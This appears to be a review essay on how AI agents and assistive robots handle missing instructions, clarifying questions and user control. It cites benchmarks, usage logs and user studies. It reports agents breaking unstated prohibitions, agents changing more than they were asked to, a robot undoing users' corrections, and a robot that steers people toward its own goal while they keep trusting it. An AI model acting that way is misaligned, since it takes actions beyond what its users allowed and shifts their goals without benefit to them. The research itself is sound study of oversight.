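AM-Bench doesn't answer agents' questions, so the gains it reports from asking are estimates. For every run in which an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues replaced the result with the same model and software's average on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the agent would get all the missing information and lose nothing by getting it late. The timing experiment shows that this assumption is optimistic.

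Its main result is about constraints. With full instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Without the goal, they succeeded in 12.5%, which clarification would have raised to an estimated 36.6%. Without the constraints, they finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke an unstated rule every time, so none succeeded. Clarification would have raised that only to 3.2%, because the agents hardly ever asked. A missing goal stops the work, but an agent can finish without noticing that a prohibition is missing. For example, the request "clean up the report folder" doesn't indicate that the legal department has forbidden anyone to move one of the files.

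### The model and the software around it

When Trinh and colleagues published HiL-Bench in April 2026, the best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 24% of the tasks when it had to ask for missing details. When given all the information, the models solved between 75% and 89%. Scores have since risen sharply. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. These numbers appear to be percentages of tasks solved. They aren't fully comparable with the paper's, since Opus 4.6 has 38 on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, but the improvement is far larger than that discrepancy.

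An agent can rarely solve one of these tasks without asking about every gap, so the leading models must now be finding most of the gaps. The leaderboard figures don't show how many needless questions these models ask.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran several coding products on HiL-Bench tasks, then tuned the products' instructions to encourage questions. After tuning, the share of tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for Codex with GPT-5.5, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7.

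Codex and Claude Code responded to different instructions. Telling Codex that it must ask or fail improved its performance and raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. That had little effect on Claude Code, which did better once the researchers removed its permission to settle doubts by looking for patterns in the existing code. The harness also affected when questions were asked. GPT-5.5 asked early in a simple research harness but explored first in Codex.

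AM-Bench, which crossed five models with four harnesses in 20,160 runs, found the same kind of dependence. When instructions were incomplete, models asked questions in 27% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 9–11% with the other three. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 8.6 points and lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will ask questions as often in a product with a different harness as it did in a benchmark.

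### Relevant and answerable

A well-timed question is still wasted if the answer would change nothing or the user doesn't know it. If a failed question yields no information, its expected value before subtracting the burden of asking is simply

chance that the user can answer × gain from the answer

If an answer would add 0.4 to the agent's chance of success but only one user in four could give it, asking the question raises that chance by an average of 0.1. Asking a question that nine in ten users could answer raises it by an average of 0.18, even if the answer would add only 0.2.

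Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated both factors for bug reports. They had a language model remove different kinds of information from real reports, then measured how well a coding agent repaired the bugs. The agent succeeded on 24% of tasks across 700 altered reports, compared with 44% with the originals. Removing error messages and similar details of the failure lowered the success rate most, followed by removing guidance on how to write the fix. Removing the description of the correct behaviour mattered less. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

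A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy, such as the full error output. "What is the middleware execution order?" might be just as relevant, but the person who reported the bug is unlikely to know the answer.

With these findings they trained CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward had four equal parts: questions should not repeat what the report already contains, should not be generic, should be answerable, and should concern the kinds of information that matter most. These are the results on 250 shortened reports, with a simulated user answering:

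| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the reward for relevance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information, about as much as GPT-5, with 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about details of the error, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

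Removing the reward for answerability eliminated nearly all of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues infer that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context, but their figures make this doubtful. The share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano's questions, also 34% answerable, still raised the success rate by seven points. The reward probably changed something else about the questions that this measure doesn't capture.

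Even CLARITI's questions were mostly unanswerable by this standard, and about one per report was useful. Real users may know more than they wrote down, or may have forgotten it. All the questions also came before the agent started work, so CLARITI would miss the kind of gap that HiL-Bench hides in a database.

### When only a few questions are possible

The order of questions matters a great deal if the user may stop answering at any moment, but little if the user will answer them all. Suppose three independent questions are worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the user is equally likely to answer one, two or all three. Asking them from most to least valuable gives an average total of 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.73, while the reverse order gives 0.47.

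In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make good use of a limited number of questions when describing an image for a picture generator. They hid between 1 and 15 details of a full description, let the model ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail, and rewarded it for the share of details in its final description. The trained model recovered 78% and the untrained one 28%. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

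The trained model had more trouble deciding when to stop asking. When it could decide for itself, with up to twice as many questions available, it usually stopped too soon and recovered less. A version trained with simulated users who lost patience at random did slightly worse with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones (66% against 69%), even though its training should have taught it to ask the most valuable question first.

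The researchers then tested the patient-trained model with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a picture and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, versus 4.9 with the untrained model, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The resulting images were also closer to the target. A test with real people is better evidence than one with simulated users, although describing a picture that stays on the screen is easier than explaining what you want done with a folder.

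The number of questions understates the effort of answering them. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the exchange ran to 267 words instead of 195. An agent limited to three questions can always ask for more in each one, and Pu and colleagues found that the most common fault in the questions they examined was combining several into one.

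In a long task, a limit on questions also gives the agent a reason to save some. If it asks them all at the start, it will have none left when it discovers a gap in the spreadsheet. This problem didn't arise in M R and colleagues' task, because the assistant did nothing between questions that could reveal a new gap.

### How far the feeding study agrees

In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, the robot that waited until it could confidently predict the person's goal left the person to do most of the early, hard work of turning the fork. Similarly, agents that learned the goal late on MCP-Atlas had already done much of the work without knowing it. In both cases, help became less valuable as the task went on, and a system that waited too long could contribute little.

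The reasons differ, though. Every bite required the same turn of the fork, whereas on MCP-Atlas knowing the goal early was valuable because the first steps depended on it. An agent that started to build its output in one format had to discard that work when the user wanted another. Javdani and colleagues also compared whole methods of assistance and never varied when the robot learned the goal. Their result supports starting the work common to all goals at once, but it doesn't show when an assistant should ask a question.

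An agent can follow both findings if it can distinguish shared steps, such as reading the report folder, from dependent ones, such as moving the first file.

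## Leaving the user in control

An agent can read the folder, ask one good question, move the right files and still leave its user annoyed about how the job went. In experiments with robot arms, people who got more help often finished faster but felt less in control, and they didn't always think the extra speed was worth it.

### Faster but not better liked

Before the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues tried their hindsight method on an easier task. Ten people with robotics experience steered an arm to a canteen, a block and a cup on a table. One joystick moved the hand horizontally and another raised and lowered it. Everyone picked up each object once with the hindsight method, which helps from the start, and once with blending, which adds help only as the hand nears a target. The participants knew the methods only as "method1" and "method2".

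People were faster with the hindsight method (*p* = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (*p* = 0.021), but they also felt less in control (*p* = 0.007). When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 on average and the hindsight method 4.1. In a direct comparison, where 1 meant blending, 7 meant the hindsight method and 4 meant no preference, the average was 2.9. Neither preference was statistically significant, and ten people are too few to be conclusive, but Javdani and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the hindsight method. One participant acknowledged getting faster with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

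The joystick recordings suggest a reason. Some people who preferred the hindsight method let the arm drift towards the objects and pushed only to steer it to the right one. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's help. Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done for one of them if it had been given the goal, and found that the person's pushes would still sometimes have opposed it. The robot was heading for the right object in a way the person didn't like. An agent can cause the same irritation if it correctly archives the old drafts but renames them all in the process.

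In the feeding experiment, people again felt less in control as autonomy increased, from direct teleoperation to blending, the hindsight method and full autonomy, with significant differences between all pairs. But this time they liked the hindsight method more than blending (*p* = 0.012) and ranked it higher (*p* = 0.006). Direct teleoperation, which was slower and took more effort than full autonomy, had a better average rank than both full autonomy and blending, though not significantly so. One participant wrote that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate".

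The preference between the two shared methods seems to have reversed when the task got harder. People may gladly give up some control to avoid the tedium of turning a fork with a two-way joystick. But the grasping result was only a trend, and the second group came from the local community, not from robotics, so difficulty is not the only possible explanation.

The feeding robot also sometimes undid users' corrections, a fault that matters for any assistant that accepts them. Its camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite. Under the hindsight method, when people tried to nudge the fork into place, the robot kept moving it back to the wrong spot. Some managed the correction anyway. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot detect such a struggle and reduce its help.

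### A dial for the amount of help

The four methods in the feeding study differed in several ways at once. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) varied only the amount of help. It measured sense of agency, a person's experience of causing and controlling what happens, in 24 people who used a joystick to steer a robot arm to an object. The robot already had the right target, so a wrong guess about the goal could not explain the results. The arbitration rule was the usual weighted sum, *a* = α × *a*_robot + (1 − α) × *a*_user, where α is the robot's share, from 0 (teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). The robot's command always pointed straight at the target.

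Collier and colleagues applied the rule only to the direction of movement. The joystick set the speed, and the arm stopped when the person let go.

Suppose the person pushes straight ahead while the target lies 90 degrees to the left, and the two commands are equally strong. The arm then moves 18 degrees to the left of the push when α is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5 and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. Collier and colleagues call the angle between the push and the actual movement the disagreement angle. They took the idea from a cognitive science theory that people feel in control when an action has the result they expected.

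Participants first grasped a small can in five pairs of attempts, without being told how much help they were getting. Most could tell two levels apart when α differed by 0.2 but not by 0.1. After each pair, they rated four statements about the second attempt, such as whether the arm had moved "as if it was obeying my will". On all four, they reported a weaker sense of agency as α rose, even though they could always stop the arm by letting go. Being able to stop a machine protects against damage, but it evidently isn't enough to make people feel that they are doing the work.

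Sense of agency was lower when the arm took a shorter path (the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52) and when the disagreement angle was larger. Collier and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between agency and performance, and propose the angle as a live estimate of how in control a person feels. But both relationships depend heavily on α, the level of help. More help shortens the path almost automatically, because the robot always heads straight for the target. The angle is zero by definition when α is zero, and it grows with α whenever the two commands differ. A better test of the angle would hold α constant and check whether people feel less in control when the robot's command differs more from theirs. The trade-off also isn't strict, since some attempts with a lot of help had both a nearly straight path and an agency score above the middle of the scale.

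Collier and colleagues then gave people a dial to set α themselves, before or during a task. Over 192 attempts at grasping a bottle or a golf ball on a tee, the average setting was around 0.5 in 54% of attempts; in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. In two thirds of the attempts, people didn't touch the dial after starting, and only 16% included a noticeable change. The dial always started at 0.5, which probably partly explains why that setting was so common. Turning the dial while steering is also extra work. Users who can change the level of help at any time may still set it only once or leave it alone, so the default matters a lot.

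### People who need the arm

Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently. The best-known study of such users, by Kim and colleagues in 2012, had people with spinal cord injuries compare manual control of a robot arm with full autonomy over three weeks. According to Collier and colleagues, autonomy took significantly less effort, but users were on average more satisfied with manual control at the end. Javdani and colleagues add that the two took about the same time.

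Other work also suggests that people want to stay in control, but not that they want no help. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, participants were impressed by an arm that could move by itself, but they wanted it as a backup for when they got stuck or felt unwell. Collier and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which Gopinath, Jain and Argall let participants tune the arbitration rule. The participants chose rules that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

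People differ in how much help they want from a robot, and their preferences can change with pain or fatigue during the day. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, therefore looked for signals that a robot could use to judge when to help more. Eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without used a robot arm for everyday tasks such as pouring cereal, controlling it with a joystick, a head switch and a device operated by sipping and puffing. On tasks they rated as harder, participants gave commands more often and the arm moved less smoothly. Among participants with injuries, difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with command frequency and −0.47 with the smoothness of the arm's path.

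Nejati Javaremi and Argall suggest that such signs could trigger more help, or a different kind. They did not test this, and their participants had no assistance to resist. In the grasping experiment, people also pushed more when they were fighting the robot. A chat assistant would face the same problem if it treated a burst of short, insistent messages as a sign that the user was struggling with the task. The user may instead be objecting to what the assistant is doing, in which case taking more initiative would make things worse.

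### Who stops a coding agent

People who use coding agents can keep control by approving each action, interrupting the work or correcting it afterwards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they did so with Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

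That is plausible, and it resembles the way a person lets a robot arm move and pushes it only to correct it. However, Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so newcomers approve each action partly because they haven't changed the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more intervention. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so the figures don't show that the same person becomes more trusting.

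On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But when Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops, only 13% of the stops were about vague or incomplete requests, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches and 12% asked for missing passwords or access. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

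*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a quite different balance. The researchers collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public software projects who had agreed to publish their logs. For the comparison with Anthropic, they used only the Claude Code sessions.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Claude Code users generally | Open-source developers who publish their logs |
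| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Agent asks | More often than users interrupt, on complex tasks | About 3% of turns |
| User interrupts | 5% of turns (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% of turns |
| User pushes back afterwards | Not reported | 45.7% of turns |

Users interrupted the agent or pushed back after about half of all prompts. Pushback here means a message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports that something is broken. The figure is approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test messages. The figure also includes people who changed their own minds, so it doesn't measure how often the agent misunderstood.

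The interruption rates are close, but the figures for how often the agent asks conflict. Different definitions of a question probably explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues give a call to Claude Code's built-in question tool as an example of a question. If they counted only such calls, they missed every question the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The mix of work matters too, since agents in their data asked in 6.8% of turns when the request was to write code and in 2.7% when it was to explain or test code.

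The populations also differ. The whole *SWE-chat* collection comes from 589 users; for comparison, a later analysis by Anthropic covered about 235,000 people. About 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions come from the project that makes the logging tool. Developers who install a tool to record their agents may write clearer requests than most, and so get fewer questions. The difference in dates probably matters less, because the two periods overlap in early 2026 and Baumann and colleagues found fairly stable rates from January to September.

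Neither dataset can show whether a question came at the right moment, or whether users who didn't interrupt a turn were satisfied or away. *SWE-chat* also misses many sessions in which people threw the work away, because the tool saves a log only when the developer saves code. Since nobody assigned users to different ways of working, designers can't tell from the figures whether more questions would have reduced the pushback.

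### When developers want to hear from the agent

Usage logs don't record what people would have preferred. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky command.

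The middle figure resembles the cases in which people fought a robot arm that was heading for the right object. Knowing the arm's goal would have prevented many of these interventions, but probably not those where people objected to its approach.

Most respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). People who reported stepping in over misunderstandings were more likely to want a check-in about ambiguity than those who didn't (66% versus 40%). So respondents mostly wanted check-ins where they had seen the agent go wrong. They weren't asking to be consulted about everything, since 43% did not choose ambiguity.

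Wu and colleagues also found that the amount of freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between people explained 28% of the variation, while differences between activities explained 2%. The rest includes individual preferences about particular activities, such as trusting an agent with testing but not with planning. This fits the robot researchers' view that no single level of help suits everyone.

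Less work did not always mean more satisfaction here either. Of the respondents, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, but half of all respondents said this and also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. About a quarter agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work.

These results are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues had to discard almost two thirds of the submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

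### Approving without looking

Asking for approval leaves the user in charge only if the user considers the request. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Respondents who gave agents more freedom also tended to look less closely when an agent did ask.

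*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) offers a way to include this step in the mathematics of shared autonomy. It models the proposal of an action, the other party's evaluation of it, and the final outcome separately, whereas ordinary models go straight from an action to its consequences. Under *advice*, the robot suggests an action and the person carries it out if convinced. Under *authorisation*, the robot carries out the action itself once the person agrees, as when a coding agent asks for permission before acting. If the person refuses in either case, they choose what to do instead.

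Their example involves three bridges. A short-sighted person would choose a safe one worth 16.6. A robot acting alone would choose another worth 120. The remaining bridge is worth 132 if the person crosses it, but its reward comes late, so the person wouldn't choose it without advice. If the person accepts the robot's advice with probability ρ, advising is worth

132 × ρ + 16.6 × (1 − ρ)

This is 126 when ρ is 0.95 and 40 when ρ is 0.2. Advising is better than letting the robot act alone only when ρ is above 0.90. The example gives later rewards more weight after acceptance than after refusal, which is a little odd, but using the higher weight throughout lowers the threshold only to 0.89.

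In Shekhar and colleagues' simulation, which had no human participants, a more attentive person is generally more likely to accept good advice. At one spot, acceptance rises from 0.56 with very low attention to 0.92 with high attention. The survey suggests that the opposite may be true with coding agents, where a distracted user may be more likely to click "yes". Someone who approves everything gets the same results as with full autonomy, but with added interruptions. The framework could represent such a person with a different acceptance rule, and it would then assign very little value to approval prompts.

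An agent shouldn't treat a high approval rate as proof that its user is in control. It would do better to ask for approval only on the few actions that deserve the user's attention, and to show what each action will change.

### Which controls carry over

Correction carries over best from robots to language-model assistants, and it works even better in words than with a joystick. A user who pushes the joystick left doesn't tell the robot why, but one who writes "leave Ana's drafts where they are" gives the agent a rule for the rest of the job. *SWE-chat* shows that people rely heavily on correction. The agent also has to keep following a correction after it is made. If the user moves a file back and the agent archives it again, the agent is repeating the fault of the robot that kept returning the fork to the wrong spot.

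Interruption works for language-model assistants only in some cases. Collier and colleagues' robot arm moved at up to 10 centimetres a second, so if a person took half a second to let go, it would travel at most 5 centimetres too far. But a language-model agent can delete a folder before the user has finished reading the command. A stop button is useful for slow work and for steps that the agent can undo, where mistakes are easy to correct anyway. For anything else, the user needs to have a say before the agent acts.

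The dial is harder to adapt to language-model assistants, since most choices about files have no midpoint. But an agent can have different permissions for different actions. For example, it might read files freely, move them only after showing the user a list, and never delete them. Wu and colleagues recommend rules like these instead of one setting for a whole session. Developers vary so much that users should be able to change the rules, but Collier and colleagues' participants rarely moved the dial once they had started. The initial settings should therefore be safe to leave alone, with the strictest rules for irreversible actions.

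Seeing a plan in advance gives users a form of control that the robot studies mostly lacked. Participants learned what the arm would do by watching it, and one complained of "unplanned motion". A language-model agent can write out its plan before it acts, so the user can object to the method as well as the goal. Developers appear to use this opportunity. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in *SWE-chat*, the agent's last step was to present a finished plan, although such steps make up only 0.1% of all agent steps. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often redirect the agent just before it starts changing code. Some of this may reflect how the software works, since presenting a plan invites a response and a rejected plan could be logged as an interruption.

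A useful plan for the folder might read "Move these six drafts to the archive, leave the spreadsheet, and delete nothing." The user can strike out one line without explaining the whole job again. Users would probably approve a 40-line plan as quickly as they approve a permission prompt.

### Work that nobody watches

All these controls are weaker when the user isn't watching. A person steering a robot arm is nearly always watching, because they have to keep pushing the joystick. They push back if the arm goes the wrong way, so when they don't, the robot has some reason to think it is on course. Most turns in Claude Code are also short, with a median of 20 to 45 seconds in the two datasets. But the longest 0.1% lasted 45 minutes or more, and few people watch a screen for that long. If the user says nothing during that time, the agent learns nothing about whether they approve.

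The user also loses the chance to catch a mistake after the first file, when it would be easiest to fix. And a user who sees only finished results has less chance to learn how the agent behaves. One participant in the grasping experiment disliked the hindsight method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning what it did.

A record of the work can replace some of this. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, those who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Careful people may check both changes and commands, so this doesn't prove that showing people changes makes them careful. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what their agents had done. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, respondents wanted more reliable work in two thirds of the answers, more visibility into what the agent does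 and why in 35%, limits on what it may do in 34%, and ways to contain or undo mistakes in 19%.

Reading a record is also harder than watching. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written was the supervision task that developers most often found very demanding (59%), and half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. A complete log of every file the agent opened would let the user check everything, but most users would never read it. Instead, after tidying the folder, the agent could list the files it moved, put the doubtful ones at the top and let the user undo each move separately.

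## Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Someone using a joystick to guide a robot arm can change its course almost at once, but someone who gives an agent the report folder and goes to lunch can't do that. The robot findings can still be useful despite such differences, but each rests on assumptions that may be false for an assistant.

### Checking a borrowed result

A designer who wants to borrow a robot result can check it in four steps:

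1. State the result narrowly, as what an experiment found or what somebody proved.
2. List what it took for granted about the user, the goal and the machine.
3. For each assumption, find an ordinary case in the assistant's work where it is false, and work out what happens to the result.
4. If the result fails, look for an extended model that restores it, and count what the extension adds in computation and in new assumptions.

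The robot method assumes a short list of goals, actions that can be averaged, and evidence that arrives without the robot having to ask for it. Earlier sections dealt with these three assumptions, but four more need checking.

| Assumption | Where the robot method uses it | Question to ask about the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The user acts as if there were no help | Inferring the goal from inputs | Did the user word the request for a reader who would interpret it? |
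| The goal is fixed | Adding up evidence from the whole session | Could the user have described the result at the start? |
| Help doesn't change the goal | Judging whether the help succeeded | Would other options have led the user to want something else? |
| Steps are small | Acting on a weak belief | How much can go wrong before the user can object? |

Suppose a person in the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues had switched to another bite halfway. The advice to start with shared work would still hold, because the fork would need to point downwards for either bite. But the rule for adding up evidence would not, because three pushes that each favoured the old bite by 2 to 1 would leave the odds at 8 to 1 against the new one. The person would need three equally clear pushes towards the new bite just to get back to even.

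### Requests written for a reader

Javdani and colleagues assumed that people steer without considering the robot's help. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot built on this assumption can become impossible to correct in time, even in a very simple task.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially assigns A a probability of only 25%.

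The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wants A has to do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time. This doubles the odds of A from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 40%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put the block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B, so the person has no way to get A. In general, a starting probability of *b* for A rises to at most 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is below one half whenever *b* is below one third.

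Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chose the move with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, since that removes all doubt. So a block at the side means the person wants A, and the robot finishes the right shape whatever it believed before.

The method takes little computing, which grows in proportion to the number of goals, the number of moves open to the person and the number open to the robot. The added assumptions are harder to meet. Every goal needs its own move, signalling must not make the task harder, and the person must be highly rational. In this example, someone who wants B has almost no reason to signal it, because the original robot would build B anyway.

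Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already raised the main objection. They proved that wrongly assuming a user who signals is never better, and can be worse, than wrongly assuming one who doesn't. The block example shows why. Suppose a quarter of people want A and the rest want B. These are the shares who get the shape they want:

| | People ignore the robot | People signal to the robot |
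|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes they ignore it | 75% | 75% |
| Robot assumes they signal | 62.5% | 100% |

The figure is 62.5% because half of the people who want B put their block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the robot confidently builds A. With these numbers, the new robot does better only if more than a third of people signal.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some knew that a learner would watch their moves and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score. Even for these people, a robot inferred the rules slightly more accurately when it took the moves literally than when it looked for signals, although the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan's data suggest that people vary too much in how they teach. Having the robot estimate how each person taught didn't help.

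Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. They tested this idea only in calculations, not with people. The added control is useful to someone who uses the same assistant every day and can learn how it reacts, but much less useful to a new user with one request.

The case for assuming that the user is trying to communicate is stronger in language than in robotics, because a request is addressed to somebody. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system based on this assumption. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both parties, carries out their own part, and mentions only a few important steps of the plan. A language model estimates how probable the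 person's words would be under each possible plan. When someone puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", CLIPS infers that they want three of each.

In another test, a person wanted one of four gems behind locked doors and made a single request, such as asking for a red key when there were several. CLIPS gave the right gem an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human observers. The average was 0.55 using only the request and 0.31 using only the person's movements. The researchers designed the 30 problems themselves, and CLIPS considered every possible goal and plan. That is feasible for four gems but not for a report folder, where a language model would have to propose candidate goals and plans.

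What a user leaves out is also evidence, but its strength depends on the agent's model of the user. Suppose 30% of users have a file that the agent mustn't move. If the agent assumes that 80% of those users would have mentioned it, a user's silence lowers the probability of such a file to 8%. If only 30% would have mentioned it, the correct figure is 23%. An agent with the wrong figure might move a file when it should have asked.

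### A wish that hasn't formed yet

A user's goal may be unknown to the assistant because the user could state it but hasn't, or it may be unformed, so that even a patient user couldn't yet describe it when asked. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an unformed goal with a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal, which feels wrong to the user, who asks for "a unique tone". The assistant asks which tone, but the user doesn't know. The user finds an emotional draft "too much" and a toned-down one "too distant", and realises only after several more turns that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing.

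A belief over fixed goals is a poor model of this conversation. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 1/3 each to a neutral, an emotional and a distant tone. It expects a question to raise its chance of writing the right essay from 1/3 to 1, so it values the question at 0.67. But the user can't answer, so the question is worth nothing. After three drafts, the user has rejected all three tones.

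The assistant could add the restrained but revealing tone as a new candidate. Under its model, though, the user would have wanted that tone all along, and a better question at the start would have revealed it. The user actually needed the two failed drafts to form the preference. The drafts were valuable partly because the user learned from them, but the usual calculation includes only what the assistant learns. Even the recent framework that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed for language fixes the user's intent before the conversation starts.

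Some evidence suggests that people do need to see alternatives. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of email writing, people who were vaguely unhappy with a passage found it easier to choose between rewritten versions than to explain what was wrong. One participant said that editing alone meant having to "first think about what my intent really is". *Conversations in Space* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people also worked out their goals while using a language model.

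Kim and colleagues extend the model by representing a wish as a tree. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may come to want one about a pet, and then one about a cat. A simulated user can ask only for details that have already formed, and a new detail forms when the assistant shows a fitting example, asks about it directly or offers enough related alternatives. They told two small models, Llama and Qwen, to help such users discover what they wanted. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions and uncovered fewer wishes than it had without the instruction on all three types of writing and drawing tasks. Qwen offered concrete options and did at least as well as it had without the instruction.

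The comparison is partly circular, because Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users to be unable to answer open questions. They also ran a study with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the assistant trained to support discovery, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with special instructions. With about 25 people per group, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person.

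The extension also makes the belief much larger. If a user may or may not want each of ten details, there are 1,024 possible goals. In Kim and colleagues' model, each wanted detail can be undiscovered, emerging or discovered. Counting unwanted, that makes four possible states per detail and more than a million combinations. Kim and colleagues avoid tracking every combination by training an assistant with simulated users, but this moves the difficulty into the simulator.

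Kim and colleagues also assume that people add to their wishes but never reverse them. This mostly held in their study, where only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal, but people spent only about 15 minutes on the task. Their assumption that the user already has a suitable latent wish is harder to check. They acknowledge that some users may start with no direction and form their wishes entirely in the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what those users end up wanting.

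### When help changes the goal

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot to change people's goals. Before using a joystick to clear two bottles from a table, the 51 participants said which one they wanted to pick up. The researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as the better choice. This represented cases where the robot has information the person lacks, such as that one bottle is too heavy.

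The robot's model includes the person's adaptability, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see it heading there. The robot moves towards its own goal and monitors the joystick. If the person follows, it continues, and if they keep pushing the other way, it switches to their goal. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted up to 0.32. At that maximum penalty, just over three steps of disagreement cancelled the one-point gain from getting the better bottle.

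Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, 12 switched to its bottle at least once in three attempts, and nine chose it on the last attempt. Among the 17 people whose robot simply helped them reach their own choice, only two switched. Trust was about equally high in both groups, and significantly lower among people whose robot always ignored them.

In the experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the other bottle was better only because the researchers had said so. They present the result as a success, and it would be one if the robot really did know better. But people gave up their own choice for no benefit to themselves and still trusted the robot, so a designer can't use high trust as evidence that an assistant has left the user's goal alone.

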